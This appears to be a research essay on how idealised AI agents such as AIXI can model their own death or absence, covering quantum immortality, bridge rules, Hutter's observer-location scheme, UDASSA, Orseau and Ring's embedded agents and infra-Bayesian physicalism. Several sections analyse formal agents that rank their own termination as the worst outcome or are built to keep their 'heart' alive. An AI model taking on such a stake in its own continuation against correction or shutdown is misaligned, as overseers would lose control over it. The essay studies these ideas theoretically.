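The disagreement can change estimates enormously. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated the natural risk of human extinction from the fact that humans have lasted about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. But they worried that a species might take a long time to produce anyone able to study its past. If that takes the whole 200,000 years, and we take it as given that such observers appear at some point, they will find a past of that length whatever the risk, so its length is no longer evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that the observers' appearance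 is itself evidence, because a species facing a high risk would probably have died out before producing them. Including this evidence brings the ratio back to a million to one.

### Getting into the box with the cat

Jack asked what to conclude from having survived. Some philosophers and physicists have gone further and asked whether an agent should expect to survive whatever it does next.

The idea comes from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* recounts a thought experiment by the physicist Euan Squires, in which someone plays Russian roulette with a gun triggered by a quantum measurement. The player dies instantly in one branch and lives in the other. The dead player observes nothing, so the player should always expect to find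 that the gun did not go off.

In 2000 the philosopher Peter J. Lewis turned this into an objection to theories of this kind. In his example, you can spend an hour in a box with Schrödinger's cat, where an atom has a 50% chance of decaying and releasing poison, or you can refuse and risk a punishment that is fairly bad but not life-threatening. Lewis argued that these theories imply you should get in, because your only successor will walk out unharmed.

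The philosopher David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in a 2001 lecture, "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?". He said that, on theories without collapse, people should divide their expectations among the branches in proportion to a physical quantity he called intensity, which plays the role of probability. But he applied this rule only to experiences. In a sentence quoted in *Expecting Immortality* (2007), he wrote that nobody should expect the experience of being dead to any degree, "because there is no such experience". On his view, people should therefore divide all their expectations among the branches in which they survive.

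Lewis thought this was bad news. People run deadly risks all the time in ordinary life, and in many of the branches where they survive, they are injured. If they should always expect to survive, they should expect to live forever in steadily worsening condition. Lewis took this as a reason to hope that the theory is false, but not as a reason to believe that it is. Lenart (2019), in *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, argues that a different account of which selves in other branches count as you removes almost all of this expectation of endless decline.

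### Replies to the argument

Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, traces the argument to one assumption, that you should weigh only outcomes that one of your successors will experience. Suppose the chance of poison is 50%, and that walking out of the box unharmed is worth 10 to you, refusing to get in is worth 8 on average, and being dead is worth 0. If you weigh every branch, getting in is worth 5 and you should refuse. If you drop the branch in which you die and rescale the other to 100%, getting in is worth 10 and you should accept, even if the chance of poison is 99.9%.

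Papineau then rejects one reason for dropping the branch, that a future in which you experience nothing can't be bad for you because only experiences have value. People care about things they will never experience. His example is someone who wants their secret garden to flourish after their death, even if nobody will ever see it. And even if only your own future experiences mattered, a future without them would still be worse than one with good ones, which is enough to compare the two. The argument also doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, so if it worked, someone who believed in a single world should get into the box too.

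Peter J. Lewis gave a different reason, which is that the probabilities of the outcomes you survive must be rescaled to add up to one. Papineau calls this premature. The person who walks out of the box can be certain they survived, but that doesn't justify being certain beforehand, when the branch containing the decision leads to death with an objective probability of 50%. *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* (2004) similarly concludes that a believer in many worlds can still match their expectations to objective probabilities, and attributes the apparent conflict to badly defined terms.

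Lewis may have been right about experiences but wrong about expectations. *Expecting Immortality* suggests that a person can have a negative expectation, which means not positively expecting any further experience. If you split like an amoeba and one of your two successors dies before waking, half of your expectation could be negative, and you need not reassign that half to the successor who wakes up.

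Papineau allows that the argument would succeed in one case, if a branch existed only where some mind was there to pick it out. There might then be no branch in which everyone was dead, and so nothing to weigh against survival. Many-worlds theorists don't have to believe that branches depend on minds, and those who think physical processes separate the branches don't. But a predictor that has normalised its hypotheses is in much the same position as an agent in that case, because normalising removes the endings it could have counted against an action.

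*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the other side, or at least tries to show that nobody has refuted it. It distinguishes the question of what I should expect to happen from the question of which futures I should expect to find myself in. The second question is conditional because it assumes that I will have a successor. Branches without one are irrelevant to it, just as childless futures are irrelevant to the question "If I had a child, what sort of home could I provide?"

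The comparison is good, but it seems to help Papineau. Thinking about the home you could provide helps you plan for a child, but it can't settle whether to have one, because you also have to consider the futures without a child. Similarly, knowing what you would experience if you survived the box can't settle whether to get in.

According to the paper, this is a disagreement about values. Someone might not count oblivion when they consider their own interests, and the usual proofs about rational choice in many worlds don't rule this out, because they take the agent's values as given. This seems right as far as it goes, but someone who has decided not to mind the cases in which they die has not learned that they will survive.

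To make the attitude more attractive, the paper tells a story about cheap fusion reactors. After they have been running for twenty years, physicists find that the reactors should be destroying the universe every few minutes by setting off a bubble that expands at the speed of light. People are terrified at first, but life goes on as usual, and most of them come to expect that it always will. The paper takes this as a point in favour of the attitude, because it is the one that people could live with. But this counts only the survivors' preferences, and the paper concedes that most of the successors of the people who started out terrified are dead and have no preferences.

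### Is survival evidence for many worlds?

A person who has survived ten rounds of quantum roulette, each with a 50% chance of death, might also conclude that many worlds must exist. If there were only one world, the chance of surviving would have been one in 1,024, but if there are many, some version of the player was certain to survive.

Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, rejects this inference. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, he argues that the player learns "I survived", not just "somebody survived", and that "I survived" is no more likely if there are many worlds. That paper objects that this argument needs a hidden fact about which of the successors was the player all along, and that many defenders of many worlds think personal identity is only a matter of psychological continuity and don't believe in such facts. It adds that the same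 argument would rule out explaining why the physical constants allow life by supposing that there are many universes with different constants, an explanation that Papineau and others find plausible.

These are real problems, but the player's inference has one too. Suppose a friend watches all ten rounds from a safe distance. For the friend, the player's survival had a one in 1,024 chance on either theory, so it gives no new reason to believe in many worlds. If the player comes to believe in many worlds, the two of them disagree although they saw the same ten rounds, which was also the problem with Sober's view of the firing squad. The paper mostly discusses cases like the reactors, in which whatever would kill the agent would also kill any observer, but it is not obvious that this should make the evidence stronger.

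### When is it right to drop the other futures?

Sober's prisoner, the anthropic shadow and the argument for getting into the box share a step. Each sets aside the histories in which the agent is absent and rescales the others until they add up to one. For a history h in which the agent survives, with S standing for survival, the rule is

$$P(h \mid S) = \frac{P(h)}{P(S)}$$

Counting only the histories in which it survives gives an agent an ordinary conditional probability, which it is entitled to use once it has survived. But it has to rescale the probabilities of all its hypotheses together. If it rescales inside each hypothesis separately, survival has a probability of one under every hypothesis and can't count for or against any of them. In the example at the start, rescaling everything together gives the risky world a probability of 0.11, while rescaling inside each world first would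 leave it at 0.5 however long the agent lived.

Looking ahead, the agent does not yet know that it will survive, and its actions may affect whether it does. Write s for the chance of surviving after an action, U for the average value of the futures in which the agent survives, and D for the average value of those in which it doesn't. The value of the action is

$$s\,U + (1 - s)\,D$$

An agent that counts only the futures in which it survives judges actions by U alone. This does no harm if every available action has the same s and D. A passenger choosing which book to take on a flight can ignore the possibility of a crash, because the choice won't affect the chance of a crash or what happens after one. Getting into the box changes s, so ignoring death gives the wrong answer. Writing a will doesn't change s but raises D, so an agent that ignored death would never write one.

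AIXI does not make this mistake when it plans, as long as it uses Leike and Hutter's definition of value. Such an agent can still properly use Lewis's expectation for plans that matter only if it survives. A cat facing ten rounds in the box, for example, has one chance in 1,024 of getting out alive, but it can sensibly decide where to eat if it does.

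## How can a description of the world alone predict what an agent will see?

An agent that cares what happens after its death needs a description of that time, which a list of its own percepts can't provide because the list ends when the agent dies. A description of the world can continue past the agent's death, or leave the agent out entirely, but it doesn't predict any percepts on its own.

In the survival history of the four-cell toy world, A looks at B and B looks at A at step 2. An agent that knows what every cell holds at every step still can't work out what it will see at step 2, because it might be A or B. It can't even work out that A sees the cell to its right, because that rule is separate from the history.

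Hutter (2009) gives a more extreme example in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. Joining the whole numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) produces an endless string that contains every finite string. A very short program can print this endless string, and if a finite string could record our whole universe, that record is somewhere in it. But to predict anything, we would have to know where the record is, and giving its position takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

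### Bridge rules

To predict what an agent will see, a description of the world needs a bridge rule, which translates states of the world into observations. Bensinger illustrates this with Cai, a small machine that takes itself to be the middle tile of a 3×3 grid. The tiles are black, white or grey, but Cai receives a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta. It guesses that the colours come in fours, one for each neighbouring tile, and that black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. With this rule, it can test theories about the tiles against the colours it receives.

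Cai can explain the colours it has seen so far in two ways. It can keep the plain colour rule and accept complicated laws of physics, in which neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, black tiles between white ones turn white, and both laws have exceptions. Or it can keep only the swapping and suppose that its senses are faulty, so that a grey tile to the north looks black. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

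This is why Bensinger wants agents to treat bridge rules as uncertain hypotheses. If Cai's designers had permanently fixed the plain colour rule, Cai could never suspect its northern sensor. But the agent has to count the complexity of both the bridge and the physics. If it counted only the physics, it could explain any experience by a universe containing one apricot, with a separate link from each atom to some part of the experience. Counting only the bridge would lead it to conclude that the world is made of things shaped exactly like its own sensations.

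Bridge hypotheses can also cover the agent's own hardware. An agent that examined its circuits under a microscope might learn that it sees blue whenever certain transistors carry a positive voltage. It would then have some reason to care what happens to the transistors.

One objection to bridging hypotheses is that nature doesn't mark which parts of the world are the agent's experience. In a computer built of gears and pulleys, the gears that do the thinking are like any others, so somebody has to decide which ones count as the agent's experience. Demski and Garrabrant raise a different doubt in MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, which describes an agent that keeps its introspective knowledge, its hypotheses about the universe and a bridging hypothesis separately. They aren't sure this structure is right, since babies don't seem to learn this way, and they find it perhaps strange that each hypothesis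 describes the world as if from outside. But the outside view helps an agent model its own absence, because the agent can leave itself out of the description. It doesn't need to locate itself in a world until it predicts its percepts.

### The price of an address

Hutter turns this into a rule for choosing theories. Let q be a program that outputs u, a complete record of a universe, and let s be a program that reads u and outputs o, the data that one observer receives. With U for the computer that runs both,

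$$U(q) = u \qquad \text{and} \qquad U(s, u) = o$$

Among all the pairs whose output matches the observations so far, choose the one with the smallest

$$\text{Length}(q) + \text{Length}(s)$$

A physicist's theory of everything is q. Hutter calls the theory complete only when s is added, because q alone does not predict what any observer will see. The program s has to find the observer and translate what it finds into data, so it includes a bridge rule.

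Specifying where an observer is takes surprisingly little information. Hutter estimates that there have been about 3×10²² stars, so 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Three more bits pick out the Earth among eight planets, and 33 pick out one person among seven billion, which gives an address of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, and perhaps a tenth of that at its shortest, or 16,000 bits. The address would add less than 1% to even that shortest program. Placing the Earth in orbit round the Sun, rather than at the centre of the universe, added three bits to the address and some code to convert orbits into positions in our sky, but it made astronomy much simpler and more accurate.

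However, these 111 bits are only enough to locate the person. The program still has to turn that person's atoms into a stream of data, and nobody knows how long the instructions for that would be. Hutter suggests reading the signals in the optic nerve and other sensory nerves. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, objects that damage to the visual cortex changes what someone experiences even if the signals from their eyes stay the same. He would have the program extract the state of the whole brain instead.

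A related scheme is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki entry *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it and later gave it up in favour of updateless choice. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) sets out the version described here. It keeps every pair of programs, rather than only the shortest, and gives each pair a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. The agent should then expect to be an observer with a high weight, usually one with a short address in a simple world.

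This assumes that the shortest program for an observer's data divides into a world and an address. Finney strongly suspected that the main contributions come from programs like this, since simple physics plus a short address should take less code than describing the observer directly. That is plausible, but a program that mixes the world and the address together might be shorter than either.

### Three worlds, one of them empty

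Some invented numbers show how the addition works. The crowd is a world with a 100-bit program and about a million robots, so a robot's address takes 20 bits. The village has a 112-bit program but only eight robots. The third world is thin gas with nobody in it. The code for reading a robot's sensors is the same length in the crowd and the village, so it can be left out.

| World | Program for the world | Address of one robot | Total |
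|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 100 bits | 20 bits | 120 bits |
| Village | 112 bits | 3 bits | 115 bits |
| Gas | 40 bits | No robot to find | None |

Hutter's rule selects the village, although the crowd is the simpler world. If only one robot in each world fits the agent's percepts so far, weighting the pairs also favours the village, which is 32 times as likely as the crowd. But if every robot fits, the crowd gets weight from a million addresses and the village from only eight, so the crowd is 4,096 times as likely. A larger population makes each address longer but supplies more of them, and these effects cancel out when everyone in the world has had the same experiences.

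They cancel exactly only if all the addresses are equally long, which they wouldn't be. Suppose that two identical robots wake up in identical rooms, and that one room's address is two bits shorter. Each robot should then be 80% sure of being in that room, though it is hard to see why a shorter address should make that more likely. Each would accept a bet that pays $30 if it is in that room and costs $70 if it isn't, and between them they would lose $40 every time.

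The gas universe is by far the simplest of the three. As a world-only hypothesis, it would have a prior 2⁶⁰ times that of the crowd. Requiring an observer does not quite eliminate it, because Hutter lets s be any program. Leuenberger points out that a locating program can do any computation and need not copy part of the universe's record. It could print the agent's percepts from a stored list without using the gas. If the agent has received only 60 bits so far, the gas and the list together take about 100 bits, which is fewer than the village hypothesis takes.

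Once the percepts run to more than 75 bits, the list is too long to compete. But s could also run the village's program itself and find the robot there, for a total of 155 bits. This pair makes the same predictions as the village, so it keeps about a trillionth of the village's weight whatever the agent sees. It seems more accurate to call this pair the village with an unused universe attached than to say that the agent gives a little probability to a world with no observers. Hutter assumes that the observer is a process inside the universe, but his equations don't require this.

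Finney had the opposite difficulty, that the scheme lets "you" be too many things. In *Summary of UDASSA*, he admits that it seems to allow "you" to be a table or the number 3. He responds by considering only things whose nature and complexity are like our own. Under that restriction, the gas contains nothing that you could be, but someone has to add the restriction to the scheme as a separate assumption.

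In both schemes, self-location is required. A world gets weight in an agent's predictions only as half of a pair.

### A body destroyed at step 50

Suppose that in the village's program an anvil falls on robot 5 at step 50 and destroys its main chip, which the locating program reads at every step. From step 50 the locating program returns nothing, while the village's program keeps running with the other seven robots. The agent's mortality follows from the physics and the rule for finding the agent, so nobody had to add a symbol for death or a program that halts.

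This looks like an easy answer to Bensinger's argument that death would always be too complicated a hypothesis for AIXI. But the agent doesn't know which locating rule is right, and other rules might find something after the anvil lands. Suppose that robot 5 has always worked at the same bench, and that three rules fit all its percepts so far:

| Locating rule | Length | What it returns from step 50 | Probability |
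|---|---|---|---|
| Read whatever is at this spot on the bench | 10 bits | Readings from the rubble | 57% |
| Follow whichever robot is using this bench | 11 bits | The percepts of robot 5's replacement | 29% |
| Follow this chip while it is running | 12 bits | Nothing | 14% |

The agent is certain that the anvil will crush its chip, yet it assigns only a 14% probability to its percepts ending. The complexity that Bensinger worried about is now in the locating rule rather than in the description of the world.

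The agent can still test these rules before it dies. Suppose engineers switch robot 5 off from step 20 to step 29 and let another robot use the bench. If the agent were whatever is at that spot, it would get ten steps of readings from an idle chip. If it were whichever robot is using the bench, it would see through the other robot's camera. Instead, its percepts jump from step 19 to step 30 by the wall clock, which fits only the rule about the running chip.

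After that, a rule under which the agent survives the anvil needs an exception, such as "skip the gaps when the chip is off, but move to the replacement if the chip is destroyed". If the exception takes 20 bits, the agent should consider its percepts about a million times more likely to end than to continue in the replacement. Because the robot has learned from being switched off what its percepts depend on, the extra bits count against survival, rather than against death as they did for AIXI. This result depends on details such as another robot having used the bench during the gap. Otherwise, the rule "whichever robot is running at this bench" would have passed the test too.

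If an observer's life is finite, Hutter fills the rest of its data with zeros rather than treating death as a failure to find the observer. This amounts to the permanent black screen that one of the AIXI specialists proposed. His formalism also has a symbol for a bit that no program ever writes, which would suit a dead observer better, but he says that one usually doesn't consider observers with incomplete data.

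On Leuenberger's account, the search for a successor never fails completely. He calls the state of a whole brain a mind-state, and asks how much an agent in mind-state a should value the pleasure or suffering in another mind-state b. His answer is a weight that depends on K(b | a), the length of the shortest program that produces b when given a:

$$w(b \mid a) \approx 2^{-K(b \mid a)}$$

ignoring a constant factor. He applies this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's teleporter, which destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. One compares the weight of the replica with the weight that the traveller's later self would have had at home. If the ratio is close to one, the teleporter is an acceptable way to travel, and if it is close to zero, using it is like suicide.

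An exact replica should get a high weight. If the anvil destroys robot 5 and nobody has made a copy, the closest remaining mind-states belong to the other robots, whose weights are smaller but not zero. Death then means losing one's nearest successors, and is a matter of degree. An agent can use these weights to decide what to value, but they give robot 5 no reason to expect to see through robot 6's camera, and Leuenberger admits that nobody can yet compute them. The agent must also locate itself in the world under this approach, since its present mind-state is its only evidence.

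### Bits that the universe computes

All these schemes treat the world and the agent's data as two things to be joined. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the separate data by moving the agent into the environment in two stages. In the first, the environment contains the agent's program and memory, but an outside computer still runs the program. At each step the agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. In the second stage the environment also runs the program, so the agent is just some of the bits that the universe computes and may overwrite.

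With actions and observations gone, what remains is the sequence of contents of the agent's part of the tape, π₁, π₂ and so on. The value of a sequence so far is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where ρ is the designers' best estimate of how the universe behaves, u is their utility function and γ is the weight they put on each step. The designers choose only π₁, up to some maximum length, and pick the one with the highest value. After that the universe takes over.

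Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent begins as a small square of cells, some of which form a pattern that they call its heart. The utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards, so the best starting pattern is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. Because gliders from outside can destroy the heart, that pattern may need quite sophisticated ways of dodging them. Death needs no special treatment, because the grid continues without the heart.

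But the designers, rather than the agent, have the model in which the heart can stop. The agent need not represent its heart, its utility or its own position, and will do so only if that helps its pattern to last. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who considers reality from outside, which an embedded agent can't do. One can reply that real programmers do choose an agent's first bits, though, as Orseau and Ring point out, the programmers are part of the universe too.

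The formula also supports Wyeth and Hutter's complaint that the model assumes too little. It ranks starting programs but doesn't describe how a good one would learn or form beliefs. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is the agent, where its boundary lies and what counts as its death. Only the Game of Life example defines death, and it does so in terms of the heart. If the utility function instead counted live cells anywhere on the grid, the same pattern could break up and nothing in the formula would mark its death.

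An agent that does model itself this way can also have problems. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that can modify themselves and see their future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, simple approaches allow such an agent to put off an important task for ever because, roughly, each version trusts the next one to do it.

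### Searching a world for the agent

If an agent knew its own program, it could search a hypothesis about the world for itself, to try to work out whether it exists there. It would then derive its location from the descriptions of its program and the world. One way to make this precise is to represent both the agent and the world as Turing machines, simple computers that read and write symbols on a tape. In each of its internal states, a machine reads the symbol under its head and follows an instruction to write a symbol, perhaps move left or right, and go to another state.

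The strictest definition requires the world machine to contain a copy of the agent's instructions. The agent's starting state is paired with some state of the world machine. Whenever the agent's instructions lead from one state to another, the world machine must do the same thing to the tape and move to a state paired with the agent's new one. The world then runs the agent as a program runs a subroutine, and it may do so once and never again, so the agent can come to an end. But once the world has started the agent, it can do nothing else until the agent has finished, so no event, such as a falling anvil, can interrupt the agent in the middle of a thought.

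A weaker definition lets the world machine do other things between two of the agent's steps, as long as some route through its states leads back to the right one. The machine may also take a different route and never return. This definition therefore allows for a world that runs alongside the agent and can interrupt it.

The weaker definition is too broad, because it counts routes through the states that the machine may never take. If the tape has two symbols and the head can move left, move right or stay put, there are six things a machine can do on reading a 0 and six on reading a 1, which makes 36 combinations. A world machine could have one state for each combination and a route from every state to every other. Whatever an agent does in a given state, some state of this machine does the same, and a route leads from it to the next state needed. By the weaker definition, this machine contains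 every possible agent, so no agent could use it to model its own absence. The strict definition has a milder form of this fault, since the copy of the agent could sit among states that the world machine never reaches.

Under both definitions, the agent also counts as present only if its program is written in one particular way. If a robot ran a rewritten program that always gave the same answers, the agent would count as absent. One can fix this by accepting any machine that computes the same function as the agent, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two machines compute the same function.

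A better test would run the world machine and look for the agent in what the machine does. This is easy in a small world like the one with four cells and three steps. In a world that runs forever, an agent that found itself would know it was there, but an agent that had not yet found itself might only need to search for longer. No algorithm can tell in every case whether a machine will ever reach a given state, so an agent might have no general way to confirm that it is absent from a world.

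## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism tell whether the agent exists in a hypothesis?

Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in late 2021, whether an agent exists in a hypothesis depends on whether its program's output affects anything in the world described. If a robot's program outputs "left", and nothing in a world would be different had it output "right", then nothing in that world needs to be running the program. Searching for a copy of the agent's instructions instead can miss an agent whose program someone has rewritten.

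Kosoy explained the idea in a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent describes the world from a bird's-eye view, without a bridge rule. It then uses its knowledge of its own source code to work out whether it exists in that world and what it sees there.

Kosoy motivates such a theory partly with a thought experiment in which somebody throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent such as AIXI has to take seriously the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. The trigger is short to describe in terms of percepts, but a black camera image is a complicated event in terms of particles and fields, so a law of nature that depended on it would be contrived. The anvil raises the same problem, because the moment when the robot's camera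 goes dark for good is just as easy to describe in terms of percepts.

### Beliefs without odds

The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent can hold a whole set of probability distributions at once, like the credal sets that Wyeth and Hutter used for AIXI's missing probability. An agent that knows nothing about a coin can include every distribution from certain heads to certain tails, with no odds on which is right. This is called Knightian uncertainty. (Strictly, Kosoy and Appel also allow probabilities that add up to less than one, but the examples below don't need them.)

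To choose a policy, the agent looks at the worst distribution in the set. If L is the loss, meaning how bad an outcome is, and Θ_π contains the distributions in which the agent follows policy π, it picks

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta \in \Theta_\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta[L]$$

If the agent averaged over the set, it would become an ordinary Bayesian again. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule it could learn, but it has no good hypothesis about the bits on odd days. If it treats the odd-day bits as fair coin tosses when two thirds of them are 0, it may never learn the even-day rule by Bayesian updating. If it instead makes no assumption about the odd-day bits, the truth is somewhere in its set, and it can expect to do at least as well as in its worst case. An embedded agent is always in this position to some extent, because the world is too big for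 it to have a complete hypothesis.

### Two programs and a lamp

An agent can be unsure about mathematics as well as physics, since it hasn't worked out what every program outputs. A hypothesis in this theory covers both. Let Γ be a set of lists, each of which gives an output for every program, and let Φ be the set of possible physical histories. A hypothesis Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (γ, φ) of a list and a history.

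Most of the lists are wrong. One might give 42 as the product of 7 and 9. Programs that never halt also get an output, which is harmless because nothing in the world could contradict it. Each hypothesis can use its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.

In a small example, program P checks whether 9,991 is prime, and program Q checks whether 9,973 is. Each outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no. The agent hasn't done the arithmetic, so it considers four possible lists of outputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output first. The physical world contains a computer that runs P and a lamp that lights up if the output is 1. The hypothesis therefore allows four pairs, 00 and 01 with a dark lamp and 10 and 11 with a lit one, and assigns no probabilities to them.

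The bridge transform works out from this hypothesis which programs the world runs. It adds a third item to each pair, a set α containing the lists that the physical history leaves open. If every list in α has the same output for P, then the history settles P's output, and the world runs P. If the lists in α disagree about P, the history doesn't depend on P's output. For a hypothesis without odds, with S as the set of pairs it allows, the rule is

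$$(\gamma, \alpha, \varphi)\ \text{passes} \iff \gamma \in \alpha\ \text{ and }\ (\gamma', \varphi) \in S\ \text{ for every }\ \gamma' \in \alpha$$

One could swap the true list for any other list in α without changing anything physical. Suppose the lamp is dark. The true list is in fact 01 (9,991 is 97 times 103).

| Lists left open (α) | What the world would be running | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
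| 01 | P and Q | Yes |
| 00, 01 | P only | Yes |
| 01, 11 | Q only | No, because 11 needs a lit lamp |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | Neither | No, because 10 and 11 need a lit lamp |

The world runs P in both cases that pass, but the transform does not determine whether it also runs Q. This causes the theory's most awkward feature.

The world can also run a program with some probability. Suppose the lamp matches P's output only 90% of the time. A lamp would behave in just this way if it copied P 80% of the time and followed a fair coin the rest of the time. The transform accordingly allows a probability of at most 20% that the world isn't running P. In general, let φ₀ and φ₁ be the distributions over physical histories when the program outputs 0 and when it outputs 1. Then

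$$\max \Pr(\text{program not running}) = 1 - d(\varphi_0, \varphi_1)$$

where d is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

When a hypothesis includes probabilities, the swapping test applies to whole distributions. We change the outputs in any way we like, drop the cases where the new list is not in α, and check that the hypothesis still allows the resulting distribution.

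Now suppose the world contains only a rock, and the agent gives P an ordinary 50% chance of outputting 1. The rock has nothing to do with P, so α should contain both outputs. But changing every 0 to a 1 raises the probability of a 1 to 100%, and the hypothesis fixes it at 50%. The only full distributions that pass are those in which α always contains a single output, so the rock counts as running P. Kosoy says that under ordinary hypotheses in general, more or less every program is always running. If the agent leaves the odds open, it allows a 100% chance of a 1, and the rock no longer has to count as running anything.

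The same problem arises when the agent already knows a program's output. If every list gives 63 as the product of 7 and 9, no history is compatible with any other answer, so even the rock counts as doing the multiplication.

When the program is the agent's own, this means that an agent whose hypotheses all fixed what it would do in a red room would count as being in a red room in every world it considered, including the one with only a rock. To model a world without itself, it must leave open what it would do if it were there. Kosoy makes the related point that an agent can compare its options only if it has Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour. The theory allows this uncertainty by having the agent choose its whole policy in advance, using hypotheses that don't fix its outputs.

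### On which inputs does the world run me?

The agent's source code, G, takes the record of its past actions and observations as input and outputs an action. In Kosoy's example, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room by comparing two cases. When the input is a red room, G outputs "lift the left hand" in one case and "lift the right hand" in the other. If the physical world differs between the two, the world runs G on that input, so the agent should expect to see a red room.

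The toy world of four cells makes a good test. In the termination history, A sees an empty cell at step 1 and moves right. If its program had output "stay", A would have been in cell 2 at step 2. At step 2 it sees B and stays in cell 3, but if it had gone back, cell 2 would have held A at step 3. So this world runs A's program on two inputs, "empty" and "empty, then B", and on nothing longer. In the never-existed history, no cell would change whatever A's program output, so nothing requires that world to run the program on any input. (This takes more than the bare history. The hypothesis also has to cover what would have happened if A had acted differently.)

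The same calculation covers both death and never having existed, without a symbol for death or a program that locates the agent. The choice between rival locating rules for robot 5 matters much less here. The rubble under the anvil doesn't depend on what the robot's program would output, so the agent has no reason to expect readings from it. A replacement running a different program isn't a successor either, but a backup running the same program with the same record would continue the agent's life. Sleep or a general anaesthetic doesn't end that life, because the record resumes where it stopped.

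Kosoy and Appel have the agent take responsibility for its output on a record only if the world has also run it on every earlier part of that record, with the actions it would really have chosen. Requiring this kind of continuity lets the agent disregard any simulation of itself with false memories. If it had to allow for such simulations whenever it made a choice, it could never trust its memory enough to learn.

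The test is whether the world runs the agent's program on a given input, perhaps with some probability, and the number of copies doesn't matter. Kosoy defends this by pointing out that two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies of an AI, but it is less clear how many copies run on one computer that does every step twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires. On her view, there is no fact about how many copies there are. In Finney's scheme, by contrast, a million identical robots get weight from a million addresses.

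The test can miss an agent when the hypothesis describes the world too coarsely. B stays in cell 4 whatever it sees, so nothing in the grid depends on its program, and the test gives no more basis for detecting B than for detecting A in a world without A. A finer description that included B's circuits would reveal B, because the circuits would differ if its program's output differed. Adding detail can reveal new programs but never rules out the ones already found.

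### Why nothing at all is the worst outcome

A physicalist agent's loss depends only on which programs the world runs and what they output. An agent that wants paperclips can only want the world to run a computation that contains them, and a simulation satisfies that as well as metal paperclips do. A selfish agent cares about its own program. In Kosoy's example, it wants the world to run its source code on an input in which it is having a nice bath and eating something tasty.

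However, the agent cannot want a program not to run. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can never be certain a program isn't running, just as the transform could not rule out Q. For example, physicists might one day find something smaller than quantum fields that encodes a great many suffering people. The agent judges every policy by its worst case, in which the program is already running, so it gains nothing by trying to prevent the program from running.

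Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Ignoring some complications, the world can run the agent's program on neither input, on red only, on green only, or on both. The losses must then satisfy

$$L(\varnothing) \ge L(R), \qquad L(\varnothing) \ge L(G), \qquad L(R) \ge L(RG), \qquad L(G) \ge L(RG)$$

Under the monotonicity principle, the agent may prefer either room to the other, but it must rank experiencing neither as worst (or tied for worst) and experiencing both as best.

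A designer could still write down a loss function that breaks the rule, but the agent would act as if it had a different one. Suppose the agent finds red rooms horrible. For each case, the loss it acts on is the highest loss among all the cases in which at least those programs run:

| What the world must be running | Loss as written | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 9 |
| Red only | 9 | 9 |
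| Green only | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

The designer wanted the agent to prefer no experience to a red room, by 5 to 9. In practice the agent is indifferent between the two, because it can never rule out that a red room exists somewhere anyway. It also treats a green room plus a red one as no worse than a green room alone.

On a larger scale, the principle means that the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and that creating an extra, disconnected world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is death. Kosoy and Appel give a formula for turning an ordinary loss function, which scores whole lives, into a physicalist one:

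$$L_{\text{phys}} = \min_{h}\ \max_{d}\ L(d)$$

Here h ranges over the records the agent experiences, and d over the full-length lives that begin with h. Suppose a full life has three steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. An agent that loses 0.2 at the first step and then dies scores 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2, the same as if it had lived on with the maximum loss at both remaining steps. If another branch of the agent lives to the end with a total loss of 0.8, the score is 0.8, because only the branch with the lowest loss counts. Kosoy and Appel call the formula somewhat arbitrary, but any other formula for a selfish agent would have to treat death as the worst case too. Wyeth and Hutter's Choquet integral had the same effect on an agent whose percepts stop.

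### Fates worse than death

Most people can imagine a life worse than no life. Kosoy admits she doesn't know how to fit this into the theory, but she has suggested several possible answers.

She and Appel thought the most likely possibility was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but people are not perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make people perfect physicalists, and people took many centuries to stop treating their own minds as special. This may be true, but it defends the theory by conceding that it does not describe people.

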